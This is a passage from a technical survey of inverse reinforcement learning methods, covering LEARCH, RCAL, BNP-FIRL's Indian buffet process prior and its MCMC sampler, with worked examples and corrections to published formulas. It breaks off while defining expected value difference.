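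The highway results don't isolate this effect from other differences between the methods. For example, FIRL grows a new tree in each round and can drop a bad split, while MMPBoost keeps every feature it has added and can only change its weight. A more direct test would add unvisited states to the classifier's training data with a target of zero. Levine and colleagues did not try this, and they leave a fuller theoretical comparison to future work. They also tested MMPBoost, a rival method, on their own task and with settings they chose, so its developers might have gotten better results with it.

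### LEARCH and outdoor navigation

MMPBoost runs linear MMP inside every round, partly to keep costs positive, as A* requires. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, describe this as hard to implement and slow to converge, and they replace it with LEARCH (short for "learning to search"). LEARCH applies gradient descent to the cost function itself instead of to a list of weights. For one demonstration, the objective is

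R[c] = C(demonstrated path) − min over all paths of [C(path) − loss(path)]

where C(path) is the sum of c(x) over the path and x is the list of feature values at a cell.

Raising c at a point on the demonstrated path increases R, and raising it at a point on the planned path decreases R. To reduce R, the cost should therefore rise along the planned path and fall along the demonstrated one, which gives the same +1 and −1 labels as in MMPBoost. This gradient is zero for feature values that occur on neither path, so LEARCH fits a regression function h to the labels and takes a small step in the direction of h. It makes the change to the logarithm of the cost:

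c(x) = exp(α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + …)

The exponential keeps every cost positive. With a step size α of 0.5, one round multiplies the cost by about 1.65 where h is 1 and by about 0.61 where h is −1, so a few rounds can produce large differences in cost between kinds of terrain.

This version might cope better with irrelevant features. When gradient descent updates ordinary weights in this multiplicative way, it quickly raises a few useful weights and shrinks the rest, which makes it robust to large numbers of irrelevant features. LEARCH updates a function instead of weights, so this robustness isn't guaranteed for LEARCH, and the highway comparison did not include it.

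Human demonstrations caused a different difficulty because some are not optimal under any cost function. If a person drives in a wide arc around a bush on a field of uniform grass, a shorter route across the grass has a lower total cost whatever cost is assigned to grass. Because the arc contains more grass than the planned path, every round lowers the cost of grass, which can spoil the fit to other demonstrations. Ratliff and colleagues reduce this effect by normalizing the two paths so that their lengths matter less. They also allow for imprecise drawing by comparing the planned path with the lowest-cost path in a corridor around the demonstration. Both changes improved results on held-out paths, as long as the corridor was not too wide.

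They used LEARCH to prepare maps for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road robot. One map covered about 60 square kilometres at a resolution of 60 centimetres, or roughly 170 million cells. FIRL's quadratic program would need a reward and a value for each cell, whereas LEARCH needs only a planner that finds a route across the map. LEARCH still requires discrete cells, but a fine enough grid can approximate continuous terrain.

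On validation paths drawn by a team member who had not worked on the maps, the average loss was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with a map engineers had tuned by hand. Crusher later drove more than 600 kilometres in monitored tests with LEARCH maps. In two direct comparisons on courses of about six kilometres, it took slightly longer routes with the learned map but incurred 23% and 15% less cost. The robot's onboard perception system, which engineers had also designed, calculated these costs, so they measure agreement with that system's estimates of risk.

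These successes still depended on much hand design. In an earlier experiment, MMPBoost learned from 301 examples of a person driving a robot and, after a few rounds, had a lower average loss than a system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. But it started from the engineers' feature maps and only added to them. With LEARCH, highly flexible regression functions often fitted the training paths better but the validation paths worse. A mostly linear cost function with a few simple trees gave the best overall results, so it still relied heavily on the supplied features.

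### Boosting without a planner

MMPBoost and LEARCH plan in every round. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) avoid this in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* with RCAL, which learns a score q(s, a) for each action and picks the action with the highest score. For each demonstrated state, RCAL applies a penalty unless the expert's action scores at least 1 higher than every other action.

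On its own, this is ordinary classification, which ignores where actions lead. RCAL therefore treats q as if it were the optimal Q function and works out what reward it would imply. A recorded transition from s to s′ under action a gives the estimate

R̂ = q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′)

RCAL adds a penalty proportional to the average absolute value of R̂, on the assumption that the true reward is zero in most situations. In each round, it trains a small classification tree on the changes that would reduce the total penalty and adds a multiple of that tree to q. It needs recorded transitions, which can come from the expert or from random behaviour, but it doesn't need the transition probabilities and never has to solve an MDP.

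The shortcut introduces an error when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with value 0 or a state with value 2, and q(s, a) = γ. The average next value is 1, so the implied reward is zero. But the two possible estimates are γ and −γ, and their average absolute value is γ, so RCAL penalizes a score that is already correct. Piot and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty is stronger than one on the implied reward itself. Their penalty also makes the problem nonconvex, so boosting may not find the best solution.

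Piot and colleagues tested RCAL on a different highway simulator, in which the expert is rewarded for speed and penalised for collisions and leaving the road. When they added 100 short random trajectories to the demonstrations, RCAL with 30 trees performed about as well as SCIRL, an IRL method with 3,645 supplied features. The feature counts are not directly comparable, because one tree can combine several inputs. The comparison with the same boosted classifier without the reward penalty is clearer, and RCAL did much better.

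However, RCAL's trees are features of the score, not of a reward, so they can become wrong when the transitions change, as a cloned policy can. Computing the implied reward exactly would require the transition probabilities, which RCAL does not use.

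## A prior over an unbounded set of logical features

BNP-FIRL uses a prior over complete sets of conjunctions, whereas FIRL and the boosting methods build features to correct errors, one split or one classifier at a time. Choi and Kim base this prior on the Indian buffet process (IBP), a probability distribution over tables of zeros and ones with a fixed number of rows and no limit on the number of columns.

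### The restaurant story

Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, describe a buffet with infinitely many dishes, which customers visit one after another. The first customer takes a random number of dishes from a Poisson distribution with mean α. (A Poisson distribution gives probabilities for the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on. With mean 1, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 are about 37%, 37% and 18%.) Customer i then does two things:

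1. For each dish that earlier customers have tried, take it with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it.
2. Try some new dishes, with the number coming from a Poisson distribution with mean α/i.

The table has a row for each customer and a column for each dish, with a 1 wherever the customer took the dish. In one random draw with α = 10, the first customer took 17 dishes. The second took 7 of those and 3 new ones.

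Popular dishes attract more customers, but every customer takes α dishes on average. The customers before customer i have taken (i − 1)α servings on average, so customer i takes an average of (i − 1)α/i old dishes and α/i new ones, which adds up to α. The order of arrival doesn't affect the distribution either, provided that we ignore the order of the columns. This is convenient when the rows have no natural order.

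The same distribution, the IBP, also arises from a table with K columns as K grows without limit. Each column has a probability drawn from a Beta distribution (a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) with parameters α/K and 1, and each row has a 1 in that column with that probability. A row then contains Kα/(K + α) ones on average. For α = 1, that is 0.91 with 10 columns and 0.999 with 1,000, so adding columns mostly adds empty ones. Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, derives the restaurant story from this limit. With finitely many columns, the number of new dishes has a binomial distribution, which approaches a Poisson distribution as K grows.

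### From dishes to formulas

In many applications of the IBP, the customers are the objects in a dataset, such as images, and the dishes are their hidden properties. In BNP-FIRL, the customers are instead the M atomic features and the dishes are the composite features, so an atomic feature that takes a dish becomes part of that composite feature's formula. K is now the number of dishes that at least one customer took.

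The IBP only determines which atomic features go into which formula. Choi and Kim add the remaining parts, so that the full model generates a reward as follows:

1. Draw a participation rate κ from a Beta distribution with parameters β₁ and β₂.
2. For each atomic feature, set its entry in the vector x to 1 with probability κ and to 0 otherwise. A 0 removes the atomic feature from every formula.
3. Draw the table Z from an IBP with parameter α. A 1 in row m and column k puts atomic feature m into formula k.
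4. Fill a second table U, of the same size as Z, by tossing a fair coin for each entry. A 1 leaves the atomic feature as it is and a 0 negates it.
5. Draw a weight for each formula, independently of the others.
6. Evaluate each formula in every state to get the columns of Φ, and compute the reward r = Φw.

The demonstrations then come from an agent that pursues the reward r imperfectly. The designer chooses the distribution of the weights. Choi and Kim, for example, allow only negative weights for taxi routes.

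A small example has three atomic features. Features a and b come from the objectworld rule: a means that the nearest object of colour 1 is less than 3 cells away, and b means that the nearest object of colour 2 is less than 2 away. Feature c means that the nearest object of colour 3 is less than 5 cells away.

| Atomic feature | x | Z (columns 1, 2, 3) | U (columns 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
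| b | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| c | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

Column 1 of Z contains a and b, and U negates neither, so the first formula is a∧b. Column 2 contains all three atomic features, but x removes c and U negates b, so the second formula is a∧¬b. Column 3 contains only c, which x removes, so the third formula is the empty conjunction, which is true everywhere. The entries of U matter only where Z and x are both 1.

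With weights of 1, −2 and 0.5, the reward is 1.5 where a and b both hold, −1.5 where only a holds, and 0.5 elsewhere. This is the objectworld rule plus 0.5 in every state.

If c were switched on, the second formula would become a∧¬b∧c and the third would become c. A single entry of x can therefore change several formulas at once.

Hahn and Zoubir (2017), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, describe this use of the IBP as feature selection more than feature learning, because the features are already known. That description fits x, which only chooses from a list supplied by a person. It fits Z and U less well, because they can form features that aren't on the list, such as a∧¬b. The criticism does hold for atomic features, which BNP-FIRL can't invent.

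### How many formulas, and how long?

In the restaurant story, the m-th customer tries α/m new dishes on average, so the expected number of formulas is αH_M, where H_M = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M is the M-th harmonic number. Griffiths and Ghahramani show that the total number of columns has a Poisson distribution with this mean. Each atomic feature appears in α formulas on average, so the expected total number of literals is αM.

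Choi and Kim's version of the highway test has 31 atomic features. Four give the car's speed, three give its lane, and 24 are distance thresholds, six for each of four kinds of vehicle. They don't report their value of α, so this calculation uses α = 1 as an illustration. H₃₁ is about 4.03, so the prior gives about 4 formulas on average. Dividing the 31 expected literals by the 4.03 expected formulas gives about 7.7 literals per formula, before x removes any.

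That is far too long for rules like those in these tests, which need two literals per formula. Formula lengths also vary widely around the average. The expected number of formulas with exactly j literals is α/j, so about a quarter of all formulas have a single literal and about 18% have 16 or more.

Long formulas are nearly useless as reward features because they hold in so few states. A fair coin decides each negation, so each literal has a 50% chance of holding in any given state, and a formula with n literals holds with probability 1/2ⁿ. In a grid of 1,024 cells, a formula with two literals is true in 256 cells on average, but one with eight is true in only 4.

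Changing α doesn't help, because it multiplies the expected number of formulas and the expected number of literals by the same factor. Supplying more atomic features makes the problem worse, because the number of formulas grows only with the logarithm of M, so most of the extra literals lengthen the formulas.

### Switching atomic features off

The vector x solves this problem. Choi and Kim adapted it from *The Infinite Hierarchical Factor Regression Model* (Rai and Daumé, 2009), which models how genes take part in biological pathways. Its customers are genes and its dishes are pathways. Most of the thousands of genes in a typical dataset belong to no pathway, so Rai and Daumé let some customers leave before choosing any dishes.

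In an ordinary IBP, any one customer is unlikely to take no dishes when α is large, and even an irrelevant customer is likely to choose popular dishes. Such a choice can be harmless in Rai and Daumé's model, because each gene has its own weight in each pathway and that weight can be zero. Literals in BNP-FIRL have no weights of their own, so an irrelevant literal usually makes its formula false in some states where the formula should be true.

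We can work out the effect of x from a property that Ghilotti, Camerlenghi and Rigon (2024), in *Bayesian analysis of product feature allocation models*, call Kolmogorov consistency. Removing a customer from the table leaves the same distribution as if that customer had never come. If x leaves five atomic features switched on, their rows therefore follow an IBP with five rows, however many features the person supplied. With α = 1, the expected values are:

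| Atomic features supplied | Switched on | Formulas with at least one literal | Literals per formula | Columns emptied by x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 31 | 4.03 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 31 | 5 | 2.28 | 2.2 | 1.74 |
| 128 | 128 | 5.43 | 23.6 | 0 |
| 128 | 5 | 2.28 | 2.2 | 3.15 |

So x keeps the formulas short by excluding any with more than five literals. It adds no short ones, so the expected number of formulas with two literals is still α/2.

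The prior also encourages formulas to share atomic features. With all 31 atomic features switched on, the expected number of copies of one particular formula with two literals, such as a∧¬b, is 1/3,720. With only five switched on, including a and b, it is 1/80. So once the demonstrations suggest that a and b matter, other formulas that use them become much more plausible.

An atomic feature that is switched on may still take no dishes, and so appear in no formula. This happens with probability e^(−α), or about 37% for α = 1.

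### Constants, duplicates and contradictions

Some columns this prior can produce look like mistakes. Most are harmless, but they make K a poor measure of the reward's complexity.

A column emptied by x, like the third one in the example, adds its weight to the reward of every state. With a weight of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this raises the value of every policy by 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so it doesn't change which policy is best. That argument holds only if the agent collects the constant forever. In Choi and Kim's taxi model, a trip ends at a destination where every feature is zero. An emptied column with a negative weight would then lower the trip's total reward with each road segment, which favours routes with fewer segments.

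Two features can also have identical formulas. Two copies of a∧b with weights 3 and −1 have the same effect as one copy with weight 2. Different formulas can also have identical columns in Z. For example, a∧b and a∧¬b use the same atomic features, so only U distinguishes them. A prior that ruled out repeated columns in Z would rule out writing the objectworld rule with these two formulas.

Contradictions come mainly from distance thresholds, because the prior doesn't account for their nesting. If a formula contains both "closer than 2" and "closer than 5" for the same colour, the two coin tosses in U have four equally likely results. Two of them make one literal redundant, and one gives a useful band of distances from 2 up to 5. The fourth, "closer than 2 but not closer than 5", is false everywhere, so the formula's weight has no effect on the reward. With n different thresholds for one colour,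 at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible results are consistent. Long formulas are especially likely to contain a contradiction. On the highway, a formula with two thresholds for each of the four kinds of vehicle has at most a (3/4)⁴ chance, or about 32%, of avoiding one. By limiting the number of atomic features in use, x therefore also reduces the number of contradictory formulas.

Redundant literals are harder to detect. "Closer than 2" and "closer than 2 and closer than 5" are true in the same states, so they fit the demonstrations equally well and differ only in their prior probability. With 31 atomic features switched on, the shorter formula is 60 times as likely under the prior as this particular longer one.

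### Formulas that add up

Several formulas can be true in the same state, and the state's reward is the sum of their weights. Additive preferences therefore need only one formula each, whereas a tree needs a leaf for every combination.

Overlapping formulas can also express a general rule with exceptions. In the version of the objectworld rule with weights of −2 for a and 3 for a∧b, the second formula is an exception to the first. The model can also express "or" with a single formula. To give a reward of 1 wherever a or b holds, it can use ¬a∧¬b with weight −1. The reward is then −1 where neither holds and 0 elsewhere, which differs from the intended reward only by a constant.

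The prior also determines how much overlap to expect between formulas. Summing over formulas of every length, and leaving out emptied columns, the expected number that hold in a given state is close to α ln 2, or 0.69α. With α = 1, about half of all states satisfy no formula and about 15% satisfy two or more. With α = 3, about 62% satisfy two or more. A larger α therefore suits a designer who expects many preferences to add up.

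This flexibility makes individual weights harder to interpret. The weight of −2 on a doesn't mean that every cell near colour 1 is bad, since the weight on a∧b may outweigh it. To find out how good a state is, a person has to add up the weights of all the formulas that hold there, whereas with a tree they only have to read the value at one leaf.

There are also many ways to write the same reward, and the prior doesn't treat them equally. For example, weights of −2 on a and 3 on a∧b give the same reward as weights of 1 on a∧b and −2 on a∧¬b. With five atomic features switched on, the prior on formulas makes the first pair of features eight times as likely as the second. The prior on the weights can reverse this preference. If the weights have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first pair of weights is about 55 times less likely than the second. With a standard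 deviation of 3, it is only about 1.6 times less likely, which isn't enough to reverse the preference.

### Choosing α and β

Choi and Kim use α to control the number of composite features and β = (β₁, β₂) to control how many different atomic features appear in them. A designer who expects a reward with about 4 composite features, built from about 5 of the 31 atomic features, can set α and β to match.

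The expected number of atomic features switched on is 31 × β₁/(β₁ + β₂), so β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 26 gives 5. Smaller values in the same proportion, such as 1 and 5.2, give the same average but raise the standard deviation from 2.9 to 4.7, which makes it more plausible that almost none or a large share of the atomic features matter. With five switched on, an average of αH₅ = 2.28α formulas have at least one literal, so α should be about 1.75 to give four such formulas.

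The prior sets no upper limit on the number of features, K, but it makes some values much more probable than others. For the earlier case of α = 1 and 31 atomic features, K is between 2 and 6 about 80% of the time, and is 12 or more only about once in a thousand draws. Demonstrations can still favour a larger K if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the prior. Rai and Daumé give α a vague prior instead of fixing it. Ghilotti and colleagues study a similar mixture of IBPs, in which uncertainty about the rate of new features spreads the probability over a wider range of K. Choi and Kim keep α fixed, so a poor choice of α is more likely to affect the result.

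Another option is to change the IBP itself, in which a single parameter controls both the number of features per object and the total number of features. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, call this undesirable and add a second parameter, written here as c. Customers are less likely to share dishes as c increases. Customer i takes an old dish with probability m/(c + i − 1) and tries αc/(c + i − 1) new ones on average. Setting c = 1 gives the original process.

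With 31 atomic features, α = 0.4 and c = 5 would give about 4 formulas with 3 literals each, even without x. These formulas are short enough, but the prior still draws their literals from all 31 atomic features. Someone who believes that most of those features are irrelevant also needs x, and Rai and Daumé's model includes both c and x.

Other kinds of knowledge are harder to express through α and β. The prior treats all atomic features alike, so the list a person supplies also determines how much weight each kind of feature gets. On the highway, 24 of the 31 atomic features are distances, so about 77% of literals drawn from the prior concern distance. Splitting the same distances more finely would raise that share, even if the designer did not intend to give distance more weight.

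The designer also cannot specify that two formulas should have related weights, for example that a∧¬b is probably bad if a∧b is good. *Extended feature allocation models* (2025) identifies a general version of this limitation, in which prior information can affect how often features occur but not how their labels depend on each other. In BNP-FIRL, the weight and negations serve as a formula's label, and the model draws them independently for every formula.

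## Sampling features and weights from the posterior

BNP-FIRL combines its prior over formulas with a likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations if the expert were pursuing a given reward. The result is the posterior, the probability of each set of formulas and weights given the demonstrations. There are far too many sets to compute the posterior directly, so Choi and Kim sample from it.

### A likelihood that allows for mistakes

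The likelihood comes from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The probability of an action rises with the exponential of its optimal Q value:

P(D | r) = Π exp(η Q∗(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(η Q∗(s, a′))

The product runs over every state s and action a in the demonstrations D, and Q∗ is the optimal Q function for the reward r. The parameter η measures confidence in the expert. When η = 0, all actions are equally likely, and when η is large, the expert almost always takes the best one. The full probability of a demonstration also includes the probability of each transition, but Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these factors cancel in the posterior.

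No action has probability zero, so a mistake by the expert makes a reward less plausible without ruling it out, whereas under FIRL's constraints a single mistake can rule out every reward. In the three-room example, an expert in an arm might walk to the centre nine times out of ten, with staying put as the only other option. The likelihood is then highest when η times the difference in Q values is ln 9, or about 2.2. At that value the centre is better than the arm, but the difference is small enough that staying put one time in ten is still plausible.

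In this model, the expert is less likely to make large mistakes than small ones. With two actions, the expert picks the worse one 27% of the time if η times the difference in their values is 1, and 0.7% of the time if that product is 5. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude an "epsilon-greedy" expert, who takes random actions at a fixed rate regardless of their values, but Choi and Kim test BNP-FIRL on such an expert.

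The demonstrations can't determine η and the scale of the reward separately, because doubling every reward and halving η leaves the likelihood unchanged. Choi and Kim treat η as given, so the prior on the weights sets the scale.

### Gibbs sampling and Metropolis–Hastings

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the two priors:

P(Φ, w | D) ∝ P(D | Φw) · P(w) · P(Φ)

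The missing constant is a sum over all possible feature sets. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing it by repeatedly changing a single guess, using rules that require only ratios of posterior probabilities. If the rules are right, each guess eventually appears in the resulting chain of guesses in proportion to its posterior probability.

BNP-FIRL uses two such rules. Gibbs sampling redraws one variable from its distribution given all the others. For a variable that is 0 or 1, this means computing the posterior, up to the constant, for both values and choosing between them in proportion. Metropolis–Hastings proposes a change and accepts it with probability min(1, ρ), where

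ρ = (posterior of new guess × probability of proposing the old guess from the new) / (posterior of old guess × probability of proposing the new guess from the old)

If the sampler rejects a proposal, it keeps the old guess and counts it again.

### Updating the existing formulas

A sweep is one pass through all the variables. It starts with x, which switches atomic features on and off, then moves to U, which negates them, and Z, which assigns them to formulas. For each entry, let L₁ be the likelihood with the entry set to 1 and L₀ the likelihood with it set to 0, with everything else fixed. The sampler has to solve the MDP to get these likelihoods.

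For the entry of x that belongs to atomic feature m, let S be the number of other atomic features that are switched on. The odds of 1 against 0 are

L₁ (β₁ + S) : L₀ (β₂ + M − 1 − S)

S appears because Choi and Kim integrate out the participation rate κ, which is probably higher when more atomic features are on. They print M where the exact formula has M − 1, but this makes little difference. With 31 atomic features, β = (5, 26) and S = 4, the chance of switching a feature on before considering the likelihood is 14.5% instead of 14.8%.

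The prior gives each entry of U an equal chance of being 0 or 1, so the odds of sampling a 1 are L₁ : L₀. If that formula doesn't use the atomic feature, the two likelihoods are equal and the update picks 0 or 1 with equal probability.

For an entry of Z, let c be the number of other atomic features in formula k. The odds that atomic feature m belongs to it are

L₁ c : L₀ (M − c)

These odds follow from the restaurant story. The order of the customers doesn't matter, so we can treat atomic feature m as the last to arrive, and the last of M customers takes a dish with probability c/M. With 31 atomic features, the prior odds against adding a second literal to a one-literal formula are 30 to 1, so the longer formula is favoured only if it makes the demonstrations more than 30 times as likely. The same rule tends to remove literals that have no effect on the likelihood. If a formula has three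 literals and one of them has no effect, each update of that literal drops it with probability 29/31, about 94%.

The sampler skips this update when c = 0, meaning that no other atomic feature belongs to the formula. A separate step handles those formulas.

### Proposing new formulas

For each atomic feature m, the sampler updates the rest of m's row in Z and can then add new formulas containing m. The formulas that contain only m, along with their negations and weights, are its private formulas ξ. The sampler draws a replacement set ξ′ from the prior, taking the number of formulas from a Poisson distribution, the negations from coin tosses and the weights from their own prior.

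Let p be the prior probability of a private set given the rest of the model, and q the probability of proposing it. The acceptance ratio is

ρ = L(ξ′) p(ξ′) q(ξ) / (L(ξ) p(ξ) q(ξ′))

Since the proposals come from the prior, q(ξ) = p(ξ) and q(ξ′) = p(ξ′). All the prior terms cancel, which leaves

ρ = L(ξ′) / L(ξ)

The prior still counts, because it determines how often the sampler proposes each set.

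This argument works only if the proposal replaces the old private formulas, as in the algorithm Neal (2011) teaches for this kind of model in *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*. Choi and Kim's printed ratio instead compares the current formulas with the same formulas plus the new ones. Taken literally, their algorithm could never delete a formula, because the update of Z skips any literal that is alone in its formula and this step only adds formulas. The number of formulas K could then only grow, and the samples would not follow the posterior. An implementation based on the paper should therefore use replacement.

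Choi and Kim also give inconsistent means for the Poisson distribution over the number of new formulas to propose, α/m in the text and α/M in the pseudocode. The correct mean is α/M. The order of the atomic features is arbitrary, so each can be treated as the last of M customers, whose expected number of new dishes is α/M. Rai and Daumé, whose sampler Choi and Kim follow, use a rate that reduces to α/M in the ordinary IBP.

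The prior confirms this. It contains on average α formulas with exactly one literal, and the M atomic features are interchangeable, so the expected number for each is α/M. With α = 1 and M = 31, a mean of α/m would produce about four proposed formulas per sweep instead of one, and the first atomic feature on the list would start 31 times as many formulas as the last.

At the correct rate, about 97% of the replacement sets in this example are empty. So when an atomic feature has a private formula, the sampler usually proposes deleting that formula. If the formula makes the demonstrations 20 times as likely, the sampler accepts the deletion 5% of the time.

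### Updating the weights

Finally, the sampler updates the weight of each formula. It draws a new value w′ from a normal distribution centred on the current value w, with a spread λ that the designer chooses. A move from w to w′ is as likely as the reverse, so the proposal terms cancel again, but this time the prior on the weights stays:

ρ = L(w′) p(w′) / (L(w) p(w))

If λ is too small, the weights barely move, and if it is too large, the sampler rejects most proposals. For taxi routes, where weights must be negative, the sampler always rejects a positive proposal because p(w′) is zero.

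These proposals do not take into account which direction would improve the fit. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses the gradient of the posterior to guide proposals in a different model, where demonstrations come from several experts. The same idea could work for the weights here, but not for x, U and Z, because the posterior has no gradient with respect to them.

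### The average reward and the readable formulas

The output is a long list of samples, each with its own formulas and weights. The feature matrices can't be sensibly averaged because the number of formulas varies between samples. But every sample assigns a reward to each state, so Choi and Kim average those rewards across samples and use this posterior mean as their estimate.

Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because it minimizes the expected squared error and because its optimal policy has the highest expected value under the posterior. The second result holds because a fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so averaging the rewards first gives the same result as averaging the values.

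The drawback is that the mean has no short list of features. Suppose that one sample has the objectworld rule as a∧b and a∧¬b (weights 1 and −2) and another has the equivalent a and a∧b (weights −2 and 3). Their average is the same reward, but it has three formulas: a∧b with weight 2, a∧¬b with weight −1 and a with weight −1. Averaging a thousand samples could produce thousands of formulas. To use the mean in a new environment, one has to keep the samples, evaluate each one's formulas there and average the results.

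To get formulas that a person can read, Choi and Kim use the single sample with the highest posterior probability. *A Bayesian Boolean Matrix Factorization with Application to Copy Number Analysis* (2026) makes the same choice for cancer data, because averaging tables of zeros and ones would produce fractions. On the taxi data, the posterior mean and the best sample predicted routes about equally well, but in general the formulas from the best sample do not exactly describe the reward the agent follows.

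The best sample can also be unrepresentative. Ramachandran and Amir warn that IRL posteriors typically have several separate peaks, and the highest one may contain little of the total probability. Griffiths and Ghahramani's review of the *Indian Buffet Process* describes a psychology example in which researchers inferred features from people's judgements of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are. Earlier methods that looked for one best set of features had found "odd" but not "even", while the posterior samples included sets with both.

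The ranking of samples by posterior density depends on the units of reward. If we make every weight ten times larger, adjust the prior on the weights to match and divide η by ten, the model makes the same predictions. But the posterior density of a sample with K formulas falls by a factor of 10ᴷ, because the probability is spread over a wider range of each weight. A sample with two formulas therefore gains a factor of 100 over one with four. The mean reward becomes ten times larger, which doesn't change its optimal policy.

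Reporting the share of samples in which each formula appears would be more informative. This requires merging formulas that hold in the same states, as *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) does for logical rules that people learn. Even after merging, the two versions of the objectworld rule would split the probability between a and a∧¬b.

### How the chain can get stuck

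A sampler mixes well if it moves between all plausible explanations in a reasonable number of sweeps. BNP-FIRL changes one entry at a time and starts every new formula with one literal, so it has to build a∧b in two steps.

The two-room world that misled the regression tree, where the expert goes to the centre only in room 1, shows how this can go. To keep the arithmetic short, let ηγ = 1, count only the first decision in each of the eight arms, and allow only two options, going or staying. Starting from no formulas, adding one with a weight of 2 multiplies the likelihood as follows:

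| Formula | Change in likelihood |
|---|---|
| a | × 0.03 |
| b | × 1 |
| a∧b | × 9.6 |

The sampler accepts a on its own only 3% of the time, because a also makes the centre of room 2 attractive. But it always accepts b, which raises the reward of every cell in room 1 equally and so affects no decision. With 31 atomic features, a then joins b about 24% of the time (odds of 9.6 to 30), provided that a is switched on and not negated. The sampler can thus use a formula with no effect on behaviour as an intermediate step, which a tree that always takes the best immediate split can't do.

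More data makes the problem harder if the sampler can only reach a better explanation by passing through worse ones. With ten times as many demonstrations, the chance of accepting *a* on its own falls from 3% to about one in 10¹⁵.

Choi and Kim don't report how long they ran the chain, how many early samples they discarded or how often the sampler accepted proposals, so there is no direct evidence on how well BNP-FIRL mixes. Zhang and Dubey (2017), in *Parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo for the Indian Buffet Process*, say that IBP samplers mix poorly when they keep parameters such as weights explicit instead of integrating them out. BNP-FIRL may have the same problem. It has to keep its weights explicit because its likelihood depends on them through the solution of an MDP.

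Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) provide evidence from objectworld in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. Their sampler groups demonstrations by expert instead of building features, but it uses the same likelihood with a softened Q function and updates the weights with the same kind of random steps. With two kinds of expert, it settled on three groups after 300 sweeps and scored 0.46 on a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping. A run of 500 sweeps found the two correct groups and scored 1. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the chain needed more time to escape the three-group solution, but another run scored 0.80 after only 100 sweeps, so chance may matter as much as the number of sweeps.

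Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampler converges quickly, but the conditions they assume give little reason to expect the same of BNP-FIRL. The theorem covers a uniform prior over the reward of each state, with no formulas. It also assumes rewards so small that the likelihood varies by at most a constant factor, so the chain never has to cross regions of much lower probability.

### Newer samplers

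One remedy is to make larger moves, such as split-merge moves, which divide one feature into two or combine two into one in a single step. *Joint modeling of multiple time series via the beta process* (2013), which uses an IBP to find behaviours shared between motion recordings, calls such moves essential to its results. In BNP-FIRL, a split could turn a into a∧b and a∧¬b with separate weights, which is the step the objectworld rule requires.

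*FBMS* (Frommlet, Lachmann and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match among recent tools. It builds regression models from generated features, which can include logical combinations of yes-or-no inputs. It keeps a limited population of features, jumps between separate peaks of the posterior, and then uses the more probable features to generate new ones. It also reports a posterior probability for each feature. It scores a set of features by integrating out the weights, which is fast for ordinary regression, but in IRL each integral would require solving the MDP for many different weights.

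*Multiple Jump MCMC* (Vogels, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) flips many binary entries at once. Each entry flips with probability ε times min(1, ρ), where ρ compares the posterior after flipping that entry alone with the current posterior. On networks of statistical dependencies, this was 100 to 200 times faster than the best existing methods. The samples are slightly wrong, with an error proportional to ε. Using this method for BNP-FIRL would require capping the number of formulas and solving an MDP for each possible flip, though these computations can run in parallel. Flips that would each raise the posterior alone may also lower it when made together, for example when two atomic features each improve a formula but contradict each other.

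Recent Bayesian IRL research has mostly tried to avoid solving the MDP. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) samples Q values and computes the reward from them, which is much easier than computing Q values from a reward. Bajgar and colleagues also work with Q values but fit an approximate distribution instead of sampling, because MCMC scales poorly to large problems. Neither approach applies directly here, because an arbitrary set of Q values implies a separate reward for every state, and that reward will almost never equal a weighted sum of a few formulas. A model could allow small deviations from the formulas, but it would then need a way to set how much of the reward they leave unexplained.

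A language model could propose better formulas than random draws, since it can use the names of the atomic features. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), a language model revises a hypothesis written in ordinary language after seeing its errors, and the algorithm accepts the revision based on the likelihood ratio alone. For BNP-FIRL, using the likelihood ratio alone is valid only when proposals are drawn from the prior, and revisions based on errors are not. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) avoids this mismatch by using the language model's distribution over programs as the prior. Doing the same for reward formulas would replace α and β with the language model's distribution over formulas, which is harder for a designer to inspect or adjust.

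## Tests on known rewards and on taxi routes

The usual way to test an IRL method is to invent a reward, compute how an expert would behave under it, and give the method only the behaviour. Most studies then measure how well an agent would do if it acted on the learned reward. Comparing the learned reward with the true one state by state would be misleading, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

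### Expected value difference and transfer

The expected value difference (EVD) is the true reward that an agent loses by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Choi and Kim average this loss over all states:

EVD = (1/|S|) Σₛ [V∗(s) − V̂(s)]

Here |S| is the number of states, V∗(s) is the value of the best policy, and V̂(s) is the value of the learned policy. Both values use the true reward.

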